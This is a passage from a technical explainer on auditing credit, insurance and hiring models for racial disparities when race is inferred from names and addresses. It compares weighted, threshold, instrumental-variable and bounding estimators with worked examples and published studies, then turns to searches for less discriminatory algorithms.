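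Raising the cutoff makes the method miss more people, which strengthens the second effect relative to the first. In the hypothetical example below, the true Black approval rate is 57% in every row. The first row uses the precision and recall found among North Carolina voters, and the second uses those from an 80% cutoff in the CFPB's mortgage sample.

| Labelling rule | e | m | Correctly labelled (c) | Wrongly included (w) | Missed (x) | Estimated rate |
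|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable group | 26% | 35% | 50% | 75% | 70% | 56.5% |
| At least 80% probability | 11% | 61% | 45% | 70% | 65% | 48% |

The looser rule gives a nearly correct estimate by luck, because the two errors almost cancel. The stricter rule produces more accurate labels but a much worse estimate, nine points too low.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. The public data contain no names, so they inferred race from the census tract alone. The threshold estimator understated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but was accurate for White applicants, so it overstated the gaps. The overstatement generally grew as they raised the cutoff from 50% to 90%, and the share of applicants with no label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the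 gaps because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, however, the threshold estimator could be too high or too low, and the weighted estimator was only slightly too low. These applicants tend to live in more mixed areas, with incomes closer to those of White applicants, so where they lived had less to do with approval. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method's error for one group will carry over to another.

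### Car insurance in North Carolina

Labels can also distort a regression, the kind of test that Colorado's draft insurance rule calls for. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* separates the effect of random mixing from the effect of place. The researchers used the same 1.85 million voters whose labels they had checked, all from the state's 100 zip codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium that a comparison website quoted for that voter's zip code, age group and sex. All quotes were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

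They then ran three regressions. The first compared premiums by self-reported race. For the second, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported race and compared these averages across the inferred labels, which isolates the effect of mixing groups. The third compared actual premiums across the inferred labels, as an auditor without self-reported race would. Each figure is the extra monthly premium, in dollars, relative to White voters.

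| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows the random mislabelling calculation with more groups. By the paper's counts, the White voters mislabelled as Black lower the average for voters labelled Black to $2.08 above the true White average, and the people from other groups mislabelled as White raise the average for voters labelled White to $0.37 above it. The difference is $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

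The last column also includes the effect of place. The labelling method, BIFSG, tended to overcount Black voters in heavily Black zip codes, where premiums were higher, and undercount them elsewhere. For Black voters, this more than offset the effect of mixing, so the audit overstated the gap by 29%. The offset was only partial for Hispanic and Asian voters.

Standard controls did not remove the overstatement. With controls for age and sex, the Black coefficient was 2.55 using reported race and 3.26 using inferred race. Adding each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced them to 1.74 and 2.27, but the coefficient using inferred race was still 31% larger. The two Asian coefficients were almost identical once the regression controlled for age and sex, and the two Hispanic coefficients were close.

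The study's design makes this result more likely than it would be in a real insurer's data. In the study, two people of the same age and sex in the same zip code have the same premium whatever their race, so nearly all of the racial gap has to come from where people live. Actual premiums also depend on credit and driving records, which can differ between neighbours. The design is therefore close to the first row of the neighbourhood table, where labels exaggerate the gap most. The sample is also effectively smaller than its 1.85 million voters, because they share at most 3,600 different premiums from 100 places. The study is good evidence that inferred race can inflate a coefficient, but it doesn't show that inflation is typical of insurance.

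### Small business loans

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found an error in the other direction in small business lending. It used applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. Lendio did not record race, so the researchers matched applicants to their LinkedIn profiles and used the photographs to classify each applicant as Black or not Black, first with an image model and then by hand. They compared the results with BISG.

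| Measure of race | Black applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6.2% | 8.5% | 2.3 points | 0.73 |
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 points | 0.84 |

BISG understated the gap by 43% and moved the impact ratio across the four-fifths threshold. The two methods still differed after the researchers controlled for lender, year and amount requested, with gaps of 1.8 points using photographs and 1.1 using BISG.

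The approval rates for each combination of the two measures help explain why.

| | BISG label: Black | BISG label: not Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black in photograph | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Not Black in photograph | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Applicants who were not Black had almost the same approval rate whether or not BISG labelled them Black. Those wrongly labelled Black had an approval rate of 8.7%, compared with 5.6% for correctly labelled Black applicants, so including them raised the estimated Black approval rate considerably. Black applicants whom BISG did not label as Black were approved only slightly more often than those it labelled correctly, so leaving them out lowered the estimate much less.

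Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of using a cutoff, so an applicant with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labelled Black. On average, this gives the same result as the weighted estimator, which underestimates the gap whenever Black applicants do worse than others with the same name and address.

That helps to reconcile the study with earlier work on mortgages. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* reports that Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018) both found larger disparities with BISG than with self-reported race. Chen and colleagues attribute such overstatement at least largely to labelling by threshold in segregated areas. Voicu (2018), also studying mortgages, found that some ways of using the probabilities understated disparities. The results therefore differ at least partly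 because of the estimator, and it would be a mistake to conclude that BISG exaggerates gaps in mortgages and hides them in business loans.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest that another cause may be lenders responding to how regulators measure race. If a lender knows its regulator uses BISG, it can improve its measured record by approving a White applicant in a mostly Black area, but not by approving a Black applicant in a mostly White one. In a model fitted to the Lendio data, an unregulated lender has a true gap of 4.4 points, which BISG measures as 3.6. If the regulator requires equal approval rates by inferred race, the lender can comply while a true gap of 1.1 points remains. The Lendio results are consistent with such behaviour but do not establish it, because the study could not observe the same lenders without regulation and, in the model, BISG understates the gap even without regulation.

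The errors also varied with education and income. In a larger sample of pandemic relief loans, among borrowers whom either measure classified as Black, those with a postgraduate degree were five percentage points more likely than the rest to be Black borrowers whom BISG missed. BISG also missed more Black borrowers in richer areas. A lender with many such customers will appear to serve fewer Black borrowers than it does. In the relief data, this undercount was much more common among online lenders than among small banks, so a regulator using inferred race could rank lenders in the wrong order.

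The size of the understatement is less certain than its direction. The researchers could classify photographs for only about 7% of the firms that applied, and people with a LinkedIn profile may differ from other applicants. They inferred most refusals from Lendio's forwarding of an application to another lender. Photographs also capture perceived race rather than self-reported race, although the two agreed closely in the relief data (a correlation of 0.87). Without data on credit risk, nobody can tell how much of the 2.3-point gap the lenders could have justified.

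### What is lost by turning probabilities into labels

Auditors can also regress approval on the probability that an applicant is Black. Suppose half of all applicants have a surname whose bearers are 80% Black, the other half have a surname whose bearers are 20% Black, and the lender approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants regardless of surname. The approval rates for the two surnames are then 64% and 76%. Labelling each applicant with the more likely race for their surname gives a gap of 12 points, and the weighted estimator gives 7.2 points. The regression divides the 12-point difference in approval by the 0.6 difference in the probability of being Black, which gives the true gap of 20 points.

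Kurbucz (2026) shows in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* that replacing race probabilities with something cruder, such as labels, before running a regression leaves the estimated gap unchanged only if the discarded information is uncorrelated with the information kept. Labels almost never meet that condition. With several racial groups, labelling can also shrink one gap much more than another.

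Labels also make the result look more certain. In simulations with 8,000 people and four groups, Kurbucz calculated 95% confidence intervals for one comparison between the groups. Intervals based on the full probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on the most probable group as a label were 39% narrower and contained it 1% of the time. A 60% confidence cutoff raised that share only to 53%, while intervals based on probabilities rounded to steps of 0.2 still contained the true value 91% of the time.

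Kurbucz then tested the method on voter turnout among 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using probabilities based on surnames alone and comparing people within the same precinct. The gaps relative to White voters are in standard deviations of the number of general elections a person voted in.

| Group | Self-reported race | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
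| Asian | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.43 |
| Black | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Using inferred race labels shrank the measured Hispanic and Asian gaps by about a fifth, while using race probabilities gave estimates close to the true gaps. For Black voters, whose race is hardest to infer from surnames, the probabilities captured almost none of a small gap and were less accurate than the labels.

The regression needs calibrated probabilities, and it also assumes that whatever predicts race has no connection with the outcome apart from race. This assumption may hold when surnames are used to study turnout, but it often fails in lending, because an address seldom satisfies it for credit. In the first row of the neighbourhood table, approval differs by 100 points between areas whose White shares differ by 0.4, so the regression would estimate an impossible gap of 250 points. Kurbucz found a milder version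 of the problem in census data on income, where the race probabilities came partly from occupation and family relationships, which also predict income. For one combination of groups, the estimated gap was seven times the true one.

### Signs of which way the error runs

An auditor without self-reported race cannot measure the error directly, but can often reasonably judge its direction, partly from the choice of estimator. In lending, a weighted estimate of the gap is more likely to be too small, and an estimate based on labels with a high cutoff is more likely to be too large.

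The error in each estimate also depends on the model's inputs. If location drives most of the decision, as in some insurance pricing, the weighted estimate should be close to the true gap, and labels will probably exaggerate it. If the model relies on income, debts or work history, neighbours of different races may get different results, and the weighted estimate will then miss part of the gap. A lender that also makes mortgages can check for this in its mortgage records, which include race. If its White mortgage applicants do better than Black applicants from the same census tract, the same is likely true of its car loans.

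Auditors who use inferred race labels need to know whether approval rates vary by place within a single group. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, they can check this using people whose surnames almost always belong to that group. If these people are approved less often in areas where more of their group live, labels based partly on address will tend to overstate the gap. Too few surnames are distinctively Black for this to work well for Black applicants, so auditors would need to ask some applicants their race.

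Trying several cutoffs takes little work and needs no extra data. A gap that widens as the cutoff rises suggests that the remaining applicants come from segregated areas with unusually high or low approval rates. A stable gap is less informative because different cutoffs can produce the same labels. In the neighbourhood table, every cutoff from 50% to just under 70% does so, and so gives the same wrong answer.

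An error in the estimated number of Black applicants is a poor guide to whether the measured gap is too large or too small. If every applicant's probability of being Black is too high by the same proportion, the excess cancels out of the weighted Black approval rate, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The overcount in the Ally case therefore did not settle the direction of the error in the gap.

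Reporting both estimates does not reliably bound the true gap. The true gap lay between them for Black and Hispanic applicants in the mortgage data that Chen and colleagues examined. But in the second row of the neighbourhood table both estimates are too large, and in the last row both are too small, at 8 and 3 points when the true gap is 20.

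## Correcting the estimate or bounding it

An auditor who knows that inferred race probably makes a gap look too small still does not know how large the gap is. To correct the estimate, the auditor needs either some self-reported race data or an assumption about how names relate to decisions. Without these, the auditor can still work out which gaps are consistent with the data.

We can compare the methods using the approval rates in the third row of the neighbourhood table. The lender approves 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants in a richer area, and 50% and 30% in a poorer one. Each area now has 1,000 applicants, and each applicant has one of two surnames. In both areas, 70% of Black and 30% of White applicants have surname A.

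| Area and surname | Applicants | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, A | 420 | 210 (50%) | 294 (70%) |
| Richer, B | 580 | 90 (16%) | 446 (77%) |
| Poorer, A | 580 | 490 (84%) | 192 (33%) |
| Poorer, B | 420 | 210 (50%) | 168 (40%) |

The auditor knows everything in the table but doesn't know which individuals are Black. The true approval rates are 71% for White applicants and 39% for Black applicants, a gap of 32 points. The weighted estimator gives 64% and 46%, a gap of 17.5 points.

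### Measuring the error on a sample

The most dependable correction uses a *validation sample*, a random sample of the logged applicants who are asked to state their race. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample from both their answers and the inferred probabilities, and the difference between the two results estimates the error. If the gap in the sample is 31 points by self-reported race and 17 by inferred race, the auditor adds the 14-point difference to the estimate for the whole log, raising it from 17.5 to 31.5. This works whatever caused the error, as long as the sample is random and nearly everyone answers.

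Most of the estimate's precision comes from the survey. Suppose the log contains 200,000 applicants in the same proportions as the table, and 1,000 of them state their race. The survey alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.8 points. Adding the inferred probabilities for the other 199,000 would narrow it only to about ±5.2, because surname and area predict race weakly in this example.

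Borrowing the error from another population is easier but risky, partly because the accuracy of inferred race varies so much. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) applied BISG with a 50% cutoff to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. About half of the people it labelled Black were not Black. In the larger test of BIFSG on voters from the same state, that share was 26%. The two tests used different methods and samples, so neither figure is a safe guide to a lender's customers. Imana and colleagues advise measuring the error on the audience used in the audit.

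Equally accurate race probabilities can produce different errors in the estimated gap. In the neighbourhood table, the probabilities were the same for both lenders, but the weighted estimate was exactly right for the lender that looked only at the neighbourhood and 17 points too low for the lender that treated Black applicants worse than their White neighbours. A lender can therefore use its mortgage records to check how well it infers race, but the error in its estimated mortgage gap may not apply to its car loans.

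### Using surnames as an instrument

Many auditors cannot obtain a validation sample. For them, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) introduces BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It assumes that surname does not help predict the outcome once race, place and other recorded traits are known. For example, White applicants named Smith and White applicants named Thomas in the same area should have the same chance of approval. The weighted estimator assumes instead that Black and White applicants named Smith in the same area have the same chance, which is usually less plausible.

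Under BIRDiE's assumption, surname is an *instrument* for race, meaning that it predicts race but has no separate connection with the outcome. If w and b are the White and Black approval rates in the richer area, the two surnames give two equations:

0.500w + 0.500b = 0.700

0.845w + 0.155b = 0.769

The only solution is w = 80% and b = 60%. The same calculation in the poorer area gives w = 50% and b = 30%. Weighting these rates by where each group lives gives overall rates of 71% and 39%, which recovers the true gap of 32 points. Real data contain far more surnames than racial groups, which helps because each surname adds an equation but no new unknown.

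Solving the equations separately in small areas can produce impossible rates, such as an approval rate above 100%. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that rules these out and can share information between areas. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each group's rates and using each person's decision to update their race probabilities. In the richer area, an applicant with surname A starts with a 50% probability of being Black. This falls to 43% if the lender approved the application and rises to 67% if it did not. Weighting applicants by the updated probabilities gives the corrected gap.

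The assumption can fail when a model uses names. Suppose the lender's model also lowers the approval rate by five points for everyone with surname A, whatever their race. The true gap becomes 34 points, but BIRDiE would estimate 44.5 because it attributes the whole difference between the surnames to race. BIRDiE is therefore a poor fit for a résumé screener that receives full names and a better fit for a credit model that doesn't.

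Removing names from the deployed model's inputs does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because surnames can also indicate national origin within a broad racial category. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans, so surname could predict credit decisions even if the lender ignored it. An auditor can partly check for this by grouping surnames by origin and adding the groups to the audit's statistical model.

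The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race let them calculate the true disparity. The outcome was registration as a Democrat, which was 54.6 percentage points more common among Black voters than among White voters.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 points |
| Threshold estimator, most probable group | 26.5 points |
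| BIRDiE | 48.8 points |

BIRDiE reduced the weighted estimator's error from 37.8 points to 5.8, consistent with the paper's claim of a reduction of up to 84%. Adding nine surname groups changed the estimated registration rates by one point on average and by 3.6 points at most. The surname assumption therefore did not hold exactly, but this had little effect on the estimates.

This is strong evidence that BIRDiE can correct a large error, but party registration differs from a lending decision. Race predicts party very strongly even among neighbours, and weighting performs worst when this is so. An error of 5.8 points would be serious in an audit where the whole gap was five points, although the error might be smaller there too.

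### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction

The researchers then applied BIRDiE to the US tax deduction for home mortgage interest. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, and the researchers were not permitted to link its records to census responses that do. They used a random 10% of returns for 2019, about 17.1 million, and inferred race from the main filer's surname and postcode area. For about 3.4 million returns without a usable location, they had only the surname.

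| Group | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 |

The researchers also estimated what each group's claim rate would be if its mortgage holders claimed as often as White mortgage holders. Lower home ownership could account for the lower Black claim rate but not fully for the Hispanic rate, which was 2.5 points below what mortgage holding alone would predict. Equalising home ownership might therefore leave some of the disparity, because claiming also depends on whether a filer has enough other deductions to make itemising worthwhile.

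No self-reported race data were available to check these results. The estimates for Asian filers warrant the most caution, because income differences by national origin could make surname predict the deduction.

### A simpler regression

In November 2025, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, proposed a simpler alternative for lenders. All three work for Stratyfy, a vendor, so they may have a commercial interest in the method. They use the regression on race probabilities already described, with one coefficient for each group's approval rate. If φ is the table of probabilities and Y the list of decisions, the estimated rates are

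β = (φᵀφ)⁻¹ φᵀY

This method is easier to run than BIRDiE, but it is inaccurate when place affects approval directly. In the running example, it gives a gap of 63.5 points, when the true gap is 32. For such cases, the researchers suggest inferring race from surname alone. This gives the correct gap in the example, but estimates are less precise because surnames alone predict race less well.

Fisher and colleagues tested these methods on 54,248 home-purchase mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The impact ratio for Black applicants, calculated from self-reported race, was 0.869. The weighted estimator with standard BISG probabilities typically missed this ratio by 10.6 percentage points and made the lenders look fairer than they were. The regression's typical error was 2.2 points.

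That improvement of almost 80% overstates the effect of the regression alone, because the race probabilities changed too. Standard BISG starts from the area's residents, who differ greatly from its mortgage applicants.

| Group | Residents | Adjusted for applicants' incomes | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28.3% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Hispanic | 45.1% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 16.8% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
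| Black | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Other | 3.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The better result came from using the income-adjusted shares, which were more accurate for some groups but not for Asian applicants. Both BIRDiE and the regression need calibrated probabilities, so an auditor should adjust the starting shares to match the applicant pool as far as possible.

The test was also designed in a way that made the surname assumption true. Public mortgage data contain no names, so the researchers drew each applicant's surname at random from the surnames of that person's racial group, which meant that surname could be connected with approval only through race. A version of BIRDiE that pooled all areas performed almost identically to the regression. In a separate simulation, the researchers let place affect approval directly, and an effect of around 30 points in one area was enough to make the regression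 less accurate than the simpler methods it was meant to replace.

### Bounds from names and places

An auditor who doubts these assumptions can calculate bounds on the disparity. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that an auditor generally cannot determine a disparity exactly from inferred race, however much data they have. The log links names and places to decisions, and the census links them to race, but neither links race to decisions. Without a further assumption, the auditor can determine the exact disparity only if name and place perfectly predict either race or the decision.

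Suppose n applicants share a surname and an area, b of them are Black, and the lender approved y of the n. The number of approved Black applicants must lie between max(0, b + y − n) and min(b, y). In the richer area, 210 of the 420 applicants with surname A are Black, and the lender approved 294 of the 420. At most 210 of the approved applicants can be White, so at least 84 must be Black.

| Area and surname | Fewest Black approvals | Most Black approvals |
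|---|---|---|
| Richer, A | 84 | 210 |
| Richer, B | 0 | 90 |
| Poorer, A | 102 | 192 |
| Poorer, B | 0 | 168 |
| All | 186 | 660 |

There are 1,000 Black applicants and 1,100 approvals in total. The Black approval rate could be as low as 18.6%, with a White rate of 91.4%, or as high as 66%, with a White rate of 44%, so the gap could be anywhere from 73 points against Black applicants to 22 points in their favour. With addresses but no surnames, the gap against Black applicants could be as large as 90 points. Adding surnames therefore narrows the range but doesn't show which group has the higher approval rate. A larger log would not narrow the range further, as with the bounds for people who decline to state their race.

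Kallus and colleagues found similar ambiguity in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They predicted race from county, income or both, and called all the resulting ranges "fairly wide". Each range included the true disparity, but also zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. The data had no surnames, so the test does not show how wide the bounds would be with full BISG.

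Bounds can be informative when the predictors are strong. The same researchers examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using data on 4,891 patients. Genetic variants predicted both race and the right dose well. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. The researchers used recorded race from half of the patients to link genes with race, and audited the other half without it.

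### Narrowing the bounds, and the tax audit study

A modest assumption can make the bounds much more useful. If Black applicants do no better than White applicants with the same surname and area, the gap in the running example must be at least the weighted estimate of 17.5 points. This settles the direction of the gap, although its size could still be as large as 73 points.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) adds a condition that also lowers the upper limit. Within each racial group, people with a higher inferred probability of being Black must tend to have worse outcomes too. More precisely, the average covariance between race and the outcome at a given inferred probability must have the same sign as the average covariance between that probability and the outcome within a given race. The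 true gap then lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate, which are 17.5 and 63.5 points in the example.

The condition does not always hold. In the second row of the neighbourhood table, Black applicants did better than their White neighbours, but more of them lived in the poorer area. The weighted estimate was 18 points and the regression would give 115, while the true gap was 10 points. A sample with self-reported race can help check the signs, even if it is too small to measure the gap precisely.

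A wide range can still support a firm conclusion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used bounds of this kind because the IRS does not know taxpayers' race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower end is a large disparity, so choosing a single figure within the range would have made the result look more precise without changing the conclusion.

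### Sensitivity analysis and the osteoporosis study

A *sensitivity analysis* asks how the result would change if the inferred probabilities were wrong by various amounts. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a formula that works for error rates as well as selection rates. For the Black approval rate, it is

error in the weighted rate = [ (1 − r) × s × e₁ − r × (1 − s) × e₂ ] / q

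Here r is the weighted estimate of the Black approval rate, s is the overall approval rate, and q is the share of applicants who are Black. The auditor has to assume values for e₁ and e₂, the average amounts by which the probabilities overstate the Black share of approved and refused applicants.

In the running example, the probabilities imply that 42% of approved applicants and 59.7% of refused applicants are Black, when the true shares are 35.5% and 67.8%. An auditor who allowed for errors of up to three points in either direction would put the Black approval rate between 43.2% and 49.3%, and would miss the true rate of 39%. Allowing for ten points would give a range of 36.2% to 56.3%, which includes the true rate. How much error an auditor needs to allow for depends on the setting. In the simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, three points was enough even when race and the outcome were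 strongly related.

The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts osteoporosis among women enrolled in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. They used a test set of 100,000 observations to estimate how often the model wrongly flagged women in four racial groups. They took some of the assumed errors from a comparison of inferred and actual group shares among people enrolling through HealthCare.gov, and also tried relative errors of 5%, 10% and 20%.

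The result depended heavily on whether mistakes about race were related to mistakes about osteoporosis. If the two kinds of mistakes were unrelated, some group differences remained even with large errors. If they were perfectly correlated and the relative error was 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the groups could not be ranked from the data.

The researchers consider unrelated errors more likely, because they see no reason why having an unusual name for one's racial group should be linked to osteoporosis. That is reasonable for names but less convincing for addresses, because BISG tends to miss Black people in mostly White areas, and their health or access to diagnosis may differ from that of Black people elsewhere. The researchers also left out Asian and multiracial women because they lacked reliable osteoporosis rates for them.

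### Auditing ad delivery from outside

An outside auditor of an advertising platform has less data, because the platform reports only totals. Researchers usually run two ads at the same time to the same audience, for example one for a job that the platform's algorithm might associate with White workers and one that should be neutral. If Black users make up a smaller share of the first ad's viewers than of the second's, the algorithm is the likely cause, since competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads.

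When researchers must build the audience from inferred race, the measured difference is too small. Suppose they target 15,000 people labelled Black, half of whom are Black, and 15,000 labelled White, of whom 15% are Black. Everyone else is White. The platform shows the first ad to 8% of Black people and 12% of White people. The report will show 1,500 viewers labelled Black and 1,710 labelled White, which looks like a modest difference. Imana and colleagues showed that, with known error rates, the researchers can recover the true delivery rates from those totals:

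7,500b + 7,500w = 1,500

2,250b + 12,750w = 1,710

The solution is b = 8% and w = 12%. The full method also allows for people in other groups and then tests whether the corrected totals differ between the two ads.

The researchers evaluated the correction only on simulated ads. With an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed moderate bias that the corrected test detected. But the correction enlarges random variation in the totals along with the real difference, and the significance test treats the corrected totals as if the platform had reported them. Some of the apparent gain in sensitivity may therefore come with more false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variance to future work. Until that work is done, the correction is better suited to estimating the size of a bias than to deciding whether it is significant.

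### Choosing by the data available

The right method depends mainly on what the auditor holds and what the model uses.

| The auditor has | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race for a random sample of the same applicants | Estimate the error from the sample and subtract it |
| Race probabilities that reflect every input the model uses | Weighted estimator |
| Names and addresses, for a model that does not use names | BIRDiE, with a check for differences by national origin |
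| Names but unreliable addresses, for a model that does not use names | Surname-only regression, if the sample is large |
| Names and addresses, for a model that uses names | Bounds, narrowed only by assumptions the auditor can defend |
| Only totals by inferred race | Correction using error rates measured on the same audience |

An auditor without a validation sample should report bounds beside any corrected figure. If the bounds include zero and BIRDiE estimates a gap of 32 points, the finding that a gap exists depends on the surname assumption. In that case, a small survey would help more than a larger log.

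## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of a Title VII case is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. For a model, the alternative is usually another model, and a developer may be able to train hundreds in a day. Having so many candidates makes good alternatives easier to find but false ones more common, because the best of several hundred models will look good partly by luck.

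### Why equally accurate models can differ

In the running example, suppose that 200 of the 2,000 White applicants and 100 of the 1,000 Black applicants are near-ties, each with a 50% chance of doing the job well, judging from the application. The employer has room for 150 of them. The current model favours long employment and passes 100 White and 50 Black near-ties. A second version favours a skills test and passes 60 White and 90 Black near-ties. Each version is right for about half of the near-ties, so the two are equally accurate overall. But the second version selects 28% of White applicants and 25% of Black applicants, instead of 30% and 21%, which raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.89.

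Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in other ways, including the size of the gap in outcomes between groups. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. Which of these models training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random choice of records the model learns from. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the model with the smaller gap, and may never see that model.

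Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much retraining alone can change the gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else. They trained three kinds of model thousands of times on data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap had a standard deviation of one to two percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and data, and of five points in the ninth. Accuracy usually varied by less than five points between the best and worst versions. They trained each model on data from fewer than 3,000 people, and they expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

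### How a search works

A search starts from the model the firm uses or plans to use, known as the *baseline*. The developer trains other versions with different random seeds, input features, settings or kinds of model. Some versions may include a fairness penalty, which changes what the training process tries to minimise:

training objective = prediction error + λ × disparity

A larger λ pushes the model harder towards equal selection rates. The developer then discards versions that do not meet the business need and plots the rest by accuracy and disparity. The versions worth considering lie on the *frontier*, which means that no other version is at least as good as they are on both measures and better on one.

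Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, ran such searches on three public datasets, using five kinds of model and several techniques for reducing disparity. They kept only models within 10% of the best accuracy, which left 250 to 464 per dataset. Some of the most accurate models came from runs that used a disparity-reducing technique, so accuracy and fairness do not always conflict. For the mortgage data, they deliberately chose a baseline off the frontier, so that example shows what an alternative looks like but not how often one exists.

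Comparing a few standard kinds of model before fine-tuning any of them is a way to begin the search with fewer resources. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for organisations with limited resources and illustrates it with five kinds of model and 2021 mortgage data.

Public mortgage data record whether the lender made the loan but not whether the borrower repaid, so a model's "accuracy" on such data is its agreement with lenders' past decisions. If lenders used to refuse creditworthy Black applicants, a model that approved them would count as less accurate, and a search for less discriminatory alternatives would wrongly discard it.

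Some techniques also create legal risks. Giving each racial group its own cutoff can remove almost any gap in selection rates, but it treats people differently by race. A developer can reduce that risk by using race only to measure and compare models, not as an input to the chosen model.

### How good the alternative has to be

The law has no single standard for when an alternative performs well enough. Gillis and colleagues found official wordings that range from "equally effective" to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) declined to require equal effectiveness in 2013 and 2023, but the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion on employment requires it.

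Lenders' practice varies too. According to Gillis and colleagues, some accept alternatives within one or two percentage points of the baseline's performance. Others accept alternatives whose performance falls within the baseline's confidence interval, or those that outperform an earlier version of their own system.

Under the confidence-interval standard, whether an alternative qualifies depends on the size of the test set. If a baseline is right about 85% of the time on 1,000 test cases, its 95% interval extends 2.2 percentage points in each direction, so an alternative that is one point less accurate qualifies. With 100,000 test cases, the interval extends only 0.2 points, and the same alternative fails. A firm could therefore collect more test data to reject alternatives, or less to accept them. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, based on what it would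 cost the business, and then test whether the alternative stays within that limit.

### Who should search, and what a search can prove

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it can be for the complaining party to prove that an alternative exists. A rejected applicant rarely has the computing power to train a comparable model, and the employer or its vendor may withhold the model and training data as trade secrets.

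*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 law review article by Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory alternative before they deploy a model. Firms already control the training process, and a search at that stage may cost little. In 2023 the CFPB urged lenders to search, but its 2026 rule removed the effects test that such a duty would rest on for most loans.

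Critics object that a search could go on indefinitely, because one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Firms may also fear that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups will lead to a claim like the one that succeeded in *Ricci*.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine what a search for a less discriminatory model can establish. Finding the least discriminatory model for a given dataset is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A firm usually cannot prove that it has found the best model, so a duty to find it would be unworkable. Laufer and his colleagues think firms are the right party to bear a duty to make a reasonable effort.

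Claimants can also overstate their case by testing an alternative on the same data used to design it. Someone who knows which of last year's applicants repaid could write a rule that approves exactly those people. The rule would be perfectly accurate on last year's log, and small changes to it could produce almost any disparity, but it would be useless for next year's applicants. An alternative therefore counts as evidence only if it works on people whose outcomes were not used to design it.

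### The best of 100 models

The same problem arises in a milder form whenever a developer chooses the best of many models. Suppose a firm trains 100 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.80, and measures each with an independent standard error of 0.03. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model will appear to have a ratio of about

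0.80 + 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.875

The search has found nothing, because every model is equally discriminatory. When the firm deploys the winner, its ratio will be about 0.80 again.

| Models compared | Average measured ratio of the best |
|---|---|
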